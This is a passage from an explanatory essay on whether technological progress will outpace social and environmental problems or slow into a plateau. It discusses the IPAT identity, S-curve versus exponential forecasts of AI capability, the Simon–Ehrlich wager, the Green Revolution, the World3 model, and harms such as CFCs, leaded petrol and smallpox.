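# Whether technological progress will outrun social problems or slow into a long plateau

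## What the two claims say and how they can be measured

Technological progress is growth in what people can make or do with the labour, machines and materials they have. Since Thomas Malthus wrote about population and food in 1798, people have argued over whether progress solves problems such as hunger, disease and pollution faster than growing populations and economies create them. In a newer debate, some forecasters expect progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), to accelerate, while others expect limited energy and money, regulation and the difficulty of the remaining work to slow it for a long time.

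The argument about problems compares the rate at which harm builds up with the rate at which people learn to prevent it. The argument about speed concerns only whether the rate of technological progress is rising, steady or falling. The two are easy to confuse, but someone can be optimistic about one without being optimistic about the other.

Economists usually measure the speed of technological progress across a whole economy by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. They cannot observe TFP directly, so they subtract the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment account for. They attribute the remainder to technology, along with better management and any errors in the figures. Suppose output grows 3% a year, capital 3% and labour 1%, and capital earns a third of income. Combined inputs then grow about 1.7%, which leaves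 about 1.3% for TFP. In AI, researchers also track compute, the computing hardware and operations that developers use to train, test and run their systems.

Here, a plateau is a long period in which the growth rate of a capability or of income stays low or falls towards zero, though the level may keep rising. A takeoff is a rapid rise in AI capabilities, far above the earlier trend.

TFP is a poor guide to whether problems are shrinking. A factory that doubles its output with the same staff and machines raises TFP, but the calculation leaves out the smoke from its chimney.

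### The race between activity and harm per unit

The simplest way to set out the race is an identity: total harm equals activity times harm per unit of activity. It came out of a quarrel, which Holdren (2018), in *A Brief History of “IPAT”*, recounts as one of the parties to it. In 1971 the biologist Barry Commoner and two co-authors wrote pollution as population times production per person times pollution per unit of production. Commoner put 95% of the blame for environmental problems on the last factor, faulty technology. John Holdren and the biologist Paul Ehrlich thought this badly wrong. In a critique published the next year they rewrote the equation as

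$$I = P \times A \times T$$

where I is impact, P population, A affluence and T the impact per unit of economic activity. (Affluence is usually GDP per person, as Holdren explains in The Habitable Planet's *Energy Challenges Interview with John Holdren*.) P times A is total activity, so the equation has the two-part form above.

If an economy's activity grows 3% a year and harm per unit of activity falls 2% a year, total harm changes by a factor of 1.03 × 0.98 = 1.0094, a rise of about 0.9% a year. Over thirty years, the problem gets about a third worse even though technology improves every year. If harm per unit falls 5% a year, the factor is 1.03 × 0.95 = 0.9785, so total harm shrinks about 2.2% a year and roughly halves in thirty years. Total harm stays constant if harm per unit falls about 2.9% a year.

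If the pace doubles in the losing case, so that activity grows 6% a year and harm per unit falls 4%, total harm rises about 1.8% a year, nearly twice as fast as before. Faster progress makes the problem worse here because the same advances that reduce harm per unit also increase the number of units. If the pace halves in the winning case, to 1.5% growth in activity and a 2.5% fall in harm per unit, total harm still falls about 1% a year. The pace of progress alone therefore doesn't determine whether total harm rises or falls. Harm can fall even with no advance at the frontier, when an old remedy reaches more people. The smallpox vaccine dates from 1796, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

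Commoner claimed that technology had made pollution worse in the post-war United States. He wrote that national output had risen 126% and pollution about ten times faster. Had he been right, T would have grown enormously, and the period would be a clear case of rapid progress making things worse. Holdren rejects the figures, arguing that they rest on selective data and bad arithmetic. In *The IPAT Equation and Its Variants*, Chertow (2000) traces how the equation's use changed over thirty years and finds that many environmentalists moved towards a more accepting view of what technology can contribute.

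Both camps could use the identity, which shows how little it proves. It is true by definition, so no figures can refute it. Estimates of each factor's share of the impact are also less reliable than they look, because the factors multiply. Goff (2025) reports that Ehrlich and Holdren, in an early application, attributed 38% of a 140% rise in energy consumption between 1940 and 1969 to population and 62% to consumption per head. If population, affluence and harm per unit all double, impact rises eightfold, an increase of 700%. Each doubling alone would add 100%, or 300 points in total. The other 400 points come from the factors acting together, and any rule for dividing them among the factors is a convention.

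The factors are also not independent, as Ehrlich and Holdren insisted from the start. A cleaner machine that is also cheaper to run tends to be used more, so a fall in T can raise A. The equation also fixes the elasticity of impact with respect to each factor, which is the percentage change in impact caused by a 1% change in that factor. Every elasticity is exactly one, so 1% more people means 1% more impact. *The POETICs of industrial carbon dioxide emissions in Japan* describes the statistical version, STIRPAT, in which researchers estimate the elasticities from data on many countries. If the elasticity for population came out at 1.2, a 1% larger population would go with 1.2% more impact. Data can show such a claim to be false, and *Socioeconomic driving forces behind air polluting emissions in Mexico* gives the reason for the new model as the original identity's lack of any such test.

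The identity also counts only harm per year, so it misses how some harms build up over time. If nothing removes a pollutant, it keeps accumulating even when emissions shrink 2.2% a year, as in the winning case. The eventual total is roughly 46 times the first year's emissions.

### Four ways a quantity can grow

The percentage growth rate is the easiest way to tell the main shapes apart. In exponential growth it is constant, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2022) writes this as $dC/dt = aC$, where C is the quantity and a is the rate.

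In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time. Suppose it rises in proportion to the quantity $C$, so that $dC/dt = aC^2$. A quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year then reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and infinity at ten. No real process can reach infinity, so the formula can describe only part of its growth. Some forecasts of an AI takeoff have roughly this shape. One argument for them is that AI research done by AI could keep speeding up without more human researchers or compute.

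Growth can also continue for ever at a falling percentage rate, as it does when growth is linear ($dC/dt = a$). A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 10 every year grows 10% in the first year, 5% a year when it reaches 200 and 1% when it reaches 1,000. By then it has reached a plateau if measured by its growth rate, even though it will keep rising without limit.

Logistic growth does have a ceiling, K:

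$$\frac{dC}{dt} = rC\left(1 - \frac{C}{K}\right)$$

When C is a hundredth of K, the bracket equals 0.99 and growth is almost exponential. When C reaches half of K, the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has halved. This is the inflection point, where yearly gains stop growing and start shrinking. The curve is S-shaped, so many writers call it a sigmoid.

An S-curve is hard to forecast because it looks like an exponential until quite late. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every year.

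| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years and a thirtyfold rise, the lowest and highest figures differ by about 3%, but ten years later they differ by a factor of more than thirty. Anyone fitting curves to the first five years would need near-perfect measurements to tell whether a ceiling existed, let alone where it was.

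Sharp and colleagues ran this experiment with simulated data, using a model of coral regrowth whose true ceiling they knew. With thirty observations from only the early and middle years, the range of ceilings consistent with the data was extremely wide. They note that observations taken far below the ceiling may carry no information about it. Epidemic forecasts have the same problem. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, an analysis of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil, estimates of the epidemic's final size became stable only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Before then, it helped to use knowledge from outside the case counts. Mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before that.

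There is a current dispute of this kind about AI. METR (2026), a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates AI models by their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's researchers had found that time horizons had grown exponentially since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's, but they concede that the comparison was unfair because METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while they had minimised errors in hours, and both sides judged the fit on the data they had used to make it.

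The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the record: an exponential, two more flexible curves that came out faster than exponential, and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. AI reaches a time horizon of one month around September 2028 on the exponential curve and in November 2027 on one of the faster curves, but almost never on the curve that levels off. Measurement error makes it even harder to choose between them. METR says the uncertainty on a single model's horizon is often a factor of two in each direction, so a gap of 3%, like the one in the table, is too small to detect.

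The argument therefore depends on what drives the curve. Ge and colleagues think a new technology kept the trend going as gains from scaling up the underlying models were flattening. That technology is training models to reason through a problem step by step, which developers have done since late 2024. Ge and colleagues prove that if capability is the product of several logistic technologies with evenly spaced inflection points, it grows exponentially before the first of those points, more slowly as each technology matures, and levels off after the last. On this view, exponential progress lasts only as long as breakthroughs keep arriving, and no one can tell from the past curve whether another will.

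Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential ends but objects to assuming that it ends now. For a process nobody understands, the essay proposes Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Dating rapid AI progress from 2019 gives another seven years, and a chance of 2/(7+2), or 22%, that it stops within two. I would not rely heavily on that number, and neither does the essay. The rule assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life, but people tend to ask how long a trend will last once it has become conspicuous.

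### What a fair test needs

Both sides have to agree on a measure before anyone knows the result. For the race between solutions and problems, the measure has to be total harm, since harm per unit can fall for decades while the total rises. It also has to count enough kinds of harm. Ehrlich and Holdren replaced Commoner's word "pollution" with "impact" because they thought "pollution" was too narrow a name for the damage.

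The measured speed of progress depends on the scale as much as on what is being measured. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in horizons, but their result means that a steady doubling of the horizon need not be a steady gain in ability. METR's suite also contains no task longer than 30 hours, which limits how long a horizon it can measure.

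Both sides also need to fix the period in advance, as the economist Julian Simon and Ehrlich did in 1980 when they bet on the prices of five metals ten years later. Otherwise each side can choose start and end dates that favor its claim. The dates must also fall where the rival forecasts differ. Astral Codex Ten puts the logistic fit by Ge and colleagues first in a list of mistaken predictions of flattening, because of the next model to come out. That is a fair criticism of the simple curve. But Ge and colleagues also published a forecast that treats reasoning as a separate technology, and it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from a model released in the first months of that year could not have shown which of the two forecasts was better.

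Finally, any measurement has to count failures along with successes. The other entries on the Astral Codex Ten list are United Nations projections that repeatedly predicted falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasts that repeatedly predicted the growth of solar power would stop. These errors are real and embarrassing, but the essay includes them because they were errors. It also describes the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then levelled off at about 3,500 km/h, so a forecast of flattening would have been right. Calculating a hit rate would require listing all the trends people were forecasting at some date and the outcome of each. Problems need the same treatment, because a history of smallpox and a history of carbon dioxide give opposite impressions of technology. The solution is to list the problems of a given year and follow every one.

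## How scarcity of food and raw materials has been met

When a material runs short, its price rises, and buyers economise first because they can do so at once. A factory scraps less copper, and a household heats fewer rooms. Over several years, buyers replace equipment and switch materials, as telephone companies did when they laid glass fibre instead of copper. Mining companies reopen deposits that were unprofitable at the old price and look for new ones. Firms usually turn to research last, because they must expect the price to stay high after the work is finished. According to HumanProgress, a project of the libertarian Cato Institute, Julian Simon listed the responses to scarcity as consuming less, searching for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling.

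The price tends to spike and then fall back because buyers and producers need time to adapt, as an invented example shows. Suppose buyers want 10% more of a metal than mines produce at today's price. In the first year, a 1% price rise might cut demand by 0.2% and raise output by 0.2%, so the price has to rise about 25% to close the gap. After ten years, the same 1% rise might cut demand by 0.6% and raise output by 0.9%, so the price only has to be about 7% above today's price.

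In this example, the price never returns to its original level. Simon made the stronger claim, quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013), that prices end up lower than before the shortage because the search turns up solutions that leave people better off than if the problem had never arisen. That can happen only if such solutions exist, which a high price cannot guarantee.

Commodity prices have repeatedly spiked and then fallen back. Jacks (2017), in *From Boom to Bust*, followed 40 commodities from 1850 and counted 91 completed cycles in which a price climbed at least 20% above its long-run trend and then returned to it. Industrialising countries drove prices up, and new mines, wells and techniques brought them down again. Most cycles took 10 to 20 years to peak and less than 35 to finish. People can tolerate waiting that long for cheaper tin, but high food prices do terrible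 harm in the meantime because poor people eat less.

### Malthus and Boserup

Malthus thought the response would fail for food. He argued in 1798 that population would inevitably outstrip the food supply, and that efforts to grow more, as Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* summarises him, would only continue the cycle of famine and poverty. Behind this lies the idea of diminishing returns: each extra worker on the same land adds less food than the one before. In modern notation, with the amount of land fixed,

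$$g_f = g_A - (1-\alpha)\,n$$

where $g_f$ is the growth of food per person, $g_A$ the rate at which farming methods improve, $n$ population growth, and α the percentage by which the harvest rises when 1% more people work the land. If α is 0.6 and population grows 2% a year, methods must improve 0.8% a year just to keep diets the same. In Malthus's account any faster improvement raises $n$ until the gain is gone.

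The Danish economist Ester Boserup reversed the causation in her 1965 book *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth*, arguing that population growth leads farmers to adopt more intensive methods. Where land is plentiful, farmers burn a patch of forest, crop it for a year or two and leave it for twenty. As their numbers grow, they shorten the fallow until they crop every field once or even twice a year. This takes ploughing, weeding, manuring and often irrigation. Farmers may know these methods for generations without using them, because the extra work is not worth it until land is short. In the equation, a higher $n$ raises $g_A$.

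Malthus and Boserup disagreed about whether better farming methods arrive independently of population growth or because of it. Boserup agreed with Malthus more than is usually recognized, since the farmers she described often work longer for each meal. Her mechanism explains how a crowded country can feed itself with known techniques. It explains less once farmers already crop every field and the soil lacks nutrients, a danger that worried the chemist William Crookes.

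### From Crookes's warning to the Green Revolution

In his 1898 presidential address to the British Association, Crookes forecast a shortage of wheat. The world's bread-eaters had increased from about 370 million in 1870 to 516.5 million, or roughly 1.2% a year, and he expected demand to exceed supply by about 1931. The Spectator reported that month that he had considered whether Britain, the United States, Russia, Canada and Australia could supply enough extra grain, and had concluded that they could not. He looked to chemistry for a remedy because wheat needs nitrogen. Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air, but its atoms are bound in pairs so tightly that wheat cannot use them. Farmers relied on manure, on crops such as clover whose root bacteria capture nitrogen, and on nitrate from Chilean deposits that would run out.

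Fritz Haber filed a patent for making ammonia, a form of nitrogen that fertiliser makers can use, on 13 October 1908, the date from which Erisman and colleagues count in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (2008). The reaction is

$$\mathrm{N_2 + 3H_2 \rightarrow 2NH_3}$$

When nitrogen and hydrogen combine to make ammonia, four molecules of gas become two, so high pressure pushes the reaction forward. Heat speeds up the reaction but also makes ammonia break down again. An iron catalyst makes the reaction fast enough at a temperature low enough to leave a useful amount of ammonia. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, then had to build steel vessels that could withstand the pressure and the hydrogen. The first factory opened in 1913.

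Crookes was right that the world would need synthetic fertiliser, but wrong about when. In 1931 synthetic fertiliser was still a minor input, yet the world had a glut of wheat because farmers had ploughed up new land in Canada, Argentina and Australia, a response he had dismissed. Haber and Bosch's process mattered far more after 1950. Visualizing Energy's *Global anthropogenic ammonia emissions, 1750-2022* states that without nitrogen fertiliser farmers could not feed nearly half of today's 8 billion people at current levels. Our World in Data, a research website, points out that better varieties, irrigation and machinery also helped raise yields.

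Traditional wheat varieties grow tall, and when farmers gave them plenty of nitrogen, the heavy heads toppled the stalks. In a programme that the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government had begun in 1943, the plant breeder Norman Borlaug crossed Mexican wheats with short-stalked plants descended from a Japanese variety. The new wheats stayed upright and put more of their growth into grain. The International Rice Research Institute, which the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up in the Philippines in 1960, did the same for rice. India imported the new wheat seed in the mid-1960s, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

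During the Green Revolution, yields in developing countries rose by 208% for wheat, 157% for maize and 109% for rice between 1960 and 2000, according to a 2012 review by the agricultural economist Prabhu Pingali. These countries' population more than doubled, while their cereal output tripled on only about 30% more land. New crop varieties accounted for only part of the increase. Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that without them, yields in developing countries would have been about a fifth lower in 2000.

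The last step in the response to scarcity, redirecting research, happened because foundations and governments chose to pay for it, which they need not have done. High prices alone were not enough, because farmers can save wheat seed and sow it again, so a private breeder selling to poor farmers could recover little of the cost. The funders gave the results away, and from 1971 an international consortium of donors, the CGIAR, funded the research centres jointly.

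In 1968, when the new seeds were already spreading, Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) reports that population has since grown from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion, calories per person have risen by more than a third, and the undernourished share in developing countries has fallen from 37% in 1969–71 to 8.2% in 2024. The last comparison slightly overstates progress, because 8.2% is the United Nations' figure for the whole world. The number of undernourished people fell by a much smaller proportion, from somewhere near a billion to somewhat under 700 million.

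### The bet of 1980

Simon wanted a test, so he offered Ehrlich a bet on the prices of raw materials and let him choose the materials and dates. Ehrlich, Holdren and the ecologist John Harte picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and staked $200 on each. If the five metals together cost more in September 1990 than in September 1980, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would pay it. The total price fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

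Accounts differ on how far prices fell. *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) gives a real fall of 36%, Reason gives more than 50%, and Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) treats the cheque as a $576 drop on $1,000, or about 58%. The 36% figure is almost certainly right. US consumer prices rose nearly 60% over the decade, so the original $1,000 was worth almost $1,600 in 1990 money, and 36% of that is about $576. Our World in Data's own figures for each metal also support the lower number. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by about 24%, and nickel and chromium only slightly, so the average could not have reached 58% even if tin and tungsten had become free.

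Simon may have won through luck rather than skill. An international agreement had held up the price of tin until 1985, and the agreement's collapse that year had little to do with how much tin was in the ground. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) recalculates the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%. The period of the actual bet, 1980 to 1990, was among his 15 worst.

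That result is weaker evidence for growing scarcity than it looks. Periods that start a year apart share nine of their ten years, so the 99 periods contain only about ten separate decades. When Our World in Data scored the bet separately for each metal and decade, the two men came out roughly level. The form of the bet also helps Ehrlich. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, $200 of each becomes $400 and $100, a combined gain of a quarter. Ehrlich would therefore win more than half the bets even if prices were volatile but had no long-run trend. Emmett and Grabowski, who analysed the wager as a financial trade in *Better lucky than good* (2022), also find that Ehrlich should usually win if the basket is chosen carefully.

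Pooley and Tupy replied by replacing inflation-adjusted prices with time prices, the hours of work needed to buy a good. If a kilogram of metal costs $10 and a worker earns $20 an hour, its time price is half an hour. On this measure, using US blue-collar pay, Simon wins 54.2% of 110 ten-year periods up to 2019. They also dropped the war years, based on a clause in the contract that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. Simon wins 69.9% of the 73 remaining periods.

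| Re-analysis | Price measure | Periods | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Adjusted for inflation | 99 of ten years | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Adjusted for inflation | 84 of twenty-five years | 40.5% |
| Pooley and Tupy | Time price | 110 of ten years | 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy | Time price, war years dropped | 73 of ten years | 69.9% |

Both changes affect the result. Pooley and Tupy count the War on Terror, which began in 2001, as a war, and so remove years when China's industrialisation was pushing up metal prices. Time prices also measure something different from what Simon and Ehrlich bet on. The article's full text at HumanProgress shows that between 1900 and 2019 the basket's dollar price rose 2,909% and hourly pay rose 23,485%, so the time price fell 87%. But general consumer prices also rose about thirtyfold, so the metals hardly changed in price relative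 to other goods, and nearly all of the fall in their time price came from higher wages. That is a large gain for workers, who in 2019 could buy almost eight baskets with the hours of work that bought one in 1900, but it is little evidence of whether tungsten is harder to find.

### What prices can show about scarcity

Jacks (2024), in *From boom to bust*, extends his price series to 42 commodities and the year 2023. Real prices in 2023 were 41% higher than in 1900, 47% higher than in 1950 and 16% higher than in 1975. These increases are slow, about 0.3% a year since 1900, but they contradict the common belief that raw materials have been getting cheaper.

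Estimates of long-run commodity price trends also depend on how much weight each commodity gets. Jacks weights each by its share of the value of production in 1975, when petroleum made up 24% of his sample. By 2011 its share was 36%, and an earlier calculation by Jacks with 2011 weights put the price rise since 1900 at 245%. He considers those weights unsatisfactory because they give more weight to whatever has risen most. By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations cites an industrial commodity index from *The Economist* that lost about half its real value between 1871 and 2010. Jacks finds the split between farmed goods and goods extracted from the ground most telling. Farmed goods have been getting cheaper for more than a century, while energy has become more expensive and metal prices have both risen and fallen.

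The choice of starting year can reverse the answer. Jacks's index has risen since 1975, but Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, finds that in 2024 it was below its 1980 level, which was near the peak of a boom. Of the five metals in the bet, only copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980.

Kiel and colleagues stress that wars, cartels, recessions and speculation also move prices, so even a perfect index would not measure scarcity exactly. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that resource prices reflect how scarce one resource is relative to another, so they cannot show whether all resources are running down together. Time prices partly meet this objection, because a general shortage would raise the hours of work needed to buy materials. But technology elsewhere in the economy can raise wages faster than mines decline, which would hide the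 shortage.

Prices and quantities together are a better test of scarcity than prices alone. *Are we running out of exhaustible resources?*, by Pretis, Hepburn and colleagues, assembled records of 48 minerals from 1957 to 2015 and looked for rising prices, falling output, and reserves shrinking relative to output. Prices had a clear upward trend only for thallium, a minor metal. The ratio of reserves to yearly output fell significantly only for iron ore and soda ash, and otherwise stayed near a median of 50 years even though output grew. Reserves are the part of a deposit that companies have identified and can mine profitably, and a company has little reason to confirm more than it will need in the next few decades, so the ratio doesn't measure how many years of minerals are left. Since it stayed steady while output rose, new reserves kept up with extraction.

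Economists expect the price of an exhaustible mineral to rise when it is close to running out and has few substitutes. A century of flat prices is therefore reassuring about the coming decades, but it provides almost no evidence about the far future. After the bet, in a remark reprinted by The Daily Omnivore, Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says all is well as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich worried more about the planet's declining capacity to absorb human impacts, which often has no price. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet on a list of such trends, but Simon refused. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, in *Care to Wager Again?*, judge that Ehrlich and Schneider would have been ahead after ten years on the indicators that can be measured.

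### The World3 model

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made the most elaborate case that the response to scarcity will eventually fail. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two co-authors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, officials and businessmen. Their computer model, World3, centers on five quantities that build up or run down: population, industrial capital, farmland, persistent pollution and non-renewable resources. In the model, industrial output is invested in new capital, which produces more output, so industry grows exponentially. As it grows, it uses up resources and adds to pollution.

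In the standard run, industry uses the easily extracted resources first, then has to devote more and more of its capital to extracting what remains, which leaves less for investment. Eventually machines wear out faster than firms replace them, and industrial capital shrinks. Agriculture, which by then depends on industrial inputs such as fertiliser, declines too, and death rates rise. Delays cause a collapse where growth might otherwise have levelled off. Because pollution takes years to reach people and crops, and a young population keeps growing for decades after families become smaller, people in the model discover a limit only after they have passed it.

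The Limits to Growth modelled a world that began with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows 4% a year, that stock lasts only about 60 years, and doubling it adds just 16 more. In a run with the doubled stock, pollution ended growth instead of resource depletion. Later runs added recycling and pollution controls that cut resource use and emissions per unit of output to a quarter, along with doubled crop yields and effective birth control. Even with all of these, growth ended before 2100. The model stayed stable only in runs where the growth of population and industry was also deliberately halted.

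Critics saw at once that the technologies were one-off improvements competing with unending growth. Output growing at 4% a year quadruples in about 35 years, which cancels a one-off cut in harm per unit to a quarter of its earlier level. In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex reran the model with technologies that improved by a small percentage every year, and found that the collapse could be postponed indefinitely. The result again depends on how fast activity grows and how fast harm per unit falls, and the model's builders had assumed the second rate rather than measured it. They replied, fairly, that real technology requires capital and takes decades to install. Their 2004 update included a scenario with continuous improvement, subject to these costs and delays, which ended in a mild decline.

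World3 also has no prices. It treats copper and coal as part of a single resource stock, so it can't represent a switch from a scarce material to a plentiful one unless the modeller adds it. The steady reserve ratios that Pretis and colleagues found are evidence against the mineral depletion in the standard run, but hardly any evidence against the runs in which pollution ends growth. The standard run put the collapse in the twenty-first century, so the absence of a collapse by 2000 does not refute the book, although its mockers sometimes claim it does.

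In 2021, Gaya Herrington, a sustainability researcher, compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the World3 model with data on population, births, deaths, food, industrial output, pollution and other variables. The data most closely fit the scenarios with doubled resources and with continuous technological improvement. Growth halts within about a decade in both, followed by collapse in the first and a gentle decline in the second. The scenarios had barely diverged by the last years of her data, so she could not tell from the fit which one the world was following. She also had to use proxies for persistent pollution, including carbon dioxide and plastic production, and a different choice could have changed the ranking.

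In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters until its output matched the historical record as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still overshot and collapsed, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than before. The largest changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution does harm, and the time it takes to develop urban and industrial land. But Nebel's group kept the model's equations, which make a collapse likely once growth meets a limit. Almost all their data also came from before the peak, so a better fit to the years of growth adds little evidence that the decline will follow, as was the case with Sharp and colleagues' simulated coral.

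## Which harms technology has reduced and what else it took

When copper runs short, its price rises and people have a reason to use less, but nobody pays a price for making smoke. Suppose 10,000 households in a town burn coal, and the smoke from each chimney does £200 of damage a year, spread evenly over the town. A household that pays £50 extra for smokeless fuel prevents £200 of damage but saves itself only 2p. If every household switched, each would pay £50 and avoid £200 of damage, but none gains by switching alone. Economists call damage to people outside a transaction an externality.

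The lack of a price on pollution also discourages research, because few firms will develop a smokeless fuel that nobody has a reason to buy. Someone outside the market has to measure the damage, and a government usually has to tax the pollution, ban it or pay for the alternative. The exceptions include vaccines, which protect the people who take them, and clean technologies that become the cheapest option.

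### Four harms that peaked and fell

Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household when they leaked. In 1928 the American engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found a safe replacement in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and manufacturers later also put them in air conditioners, fire extinguishers and aerosol cans. Output was growing about 10% a year when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits them and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from that light. The reactions do not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

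In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, 2026) explains that scientists draw the edge of this "hole" where ozone drops below 220 Dobson units, a measure of the total ozone overhead. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It began with partial cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals such as CFCs, which later meetings turned into a phase-out. Rich countries paid poorer ones to convert their factories, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. The law, or the expectation of it, produced much of the technology for replacing these chemicals. The chemical company DuPont had largely dropped its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked likely.

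Countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, the UN's weather agency, WMO, reports (2026). At its worst, it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. Weather changes the hole from year to year, so one good season is weak evidence of recovery, but the agency says the recovery began in 2000. Full recovery will take decades more because some CFCs stay in the air for about a century.

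In 1921 Midgley had also discovered that a lead compound stops petrol from igniting too early in an engine. Several workers at the plants that made it died in 1924, but a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no grounds for a ban. American petrol sales grew about 4% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, and the use of lead grew with them. In the 1960s the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

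Lead pollution then fell partly because of a law about other pollutants. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits on exhaust gases that carmakers could meet only with catalytic converters, and lead ruins the metals in a converter. New American cars therefore needed unleaded petrol from 1975, while separate rules made refiners reduce the lead in leaded petrol. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. Other countries followed slowly, and Algeria, the last to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

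It is easy to give the Clean Air Act of 1956 too much credit for clearing London's smoke, which was already declining. John Evelyn published a pamphlet against the smoke in 1661, and the city's coal use grew between 2% and 3% a year through the nineteenth century. According to historical reconstructions, the smoke peaked around 1890, and gas cookers and the spread of the city into suburbs then thinned it for sixty years. Even so, a five-day smog in December 1952 killed about 4,000 people by the official count and perhaps 12,000 by later estimates. The Act sped up the decline by letting councils ban smoky fuel from whole districts and covering most of the cost of converting fireplaces. In Chinese cities, by contrast, the air improved quickly only after the government began forcing power stations and factories to clean up in 2013. Delhi's air is still filthy, although the same pollution-control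 equipment is on sale in India.

Smallpox had the oldest remedy, a vaccine dating from 1796. It benefited whoever received it, so it spread without any treaty, but in 1967 the disease still infected more than 10 million people a year. The World Health Organization then began an intensified campaign with freeze-dried vaccine, which survives tropical heat, and a forked needle that used less vaccine per person. Its teams also began searching for outbreaks and vaccinating everyone around each case, which stopped transmission even where most people were unprotected. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

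The table adds two harms that have not yielded in the same way.

| Harm | Recognised | Earlier growth | Technology | Law or institution | Peak and fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | About 10% a year | Substitute chemicals | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | CFC output peaked in the late 1980s; 99% phased out |
| Leaded petrol | 1920s, with stronger evidence from the 1960s | About 4% a year in the US | Converters, other ways to prevent knocking | US rules from the 1970s, then bans elsewhere | US use peaked around 1970; last country stopped in 2021 |
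| London's coal smoke | By 1661 | Coal use up 2–3% a year | Gas, electricity, smokeless fuel | Clean Air Act, 1956 | Peaked around 1890; largely gone by the 1980s |
| Smallpox | Antiquity | No steady trend | Vaccine, 1796 | Global campaign, 1967 | Last natural case in 1977 |
| Carbon dioxide | 1896 as theory, 1958 by direct measurement | 4–5% a year in the 1960s | Solar, wind, nuclear, electric cars | National policies, Paris Agreement of 2015 | No confirmed peak |
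| Antibiotic resistance | 1940s | Differs by drug and microbe | New drugs, vaccines, faster tests | Prescription rules | No peak |

CFC output was growing faster than any other harm in the table, yet governments dealt with it soonest. Their task was easier because few companies made CFCs and customers hardly noticed the substitutes. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from fuels that supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

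### Carbon dioxide and the two kinds of decoupling

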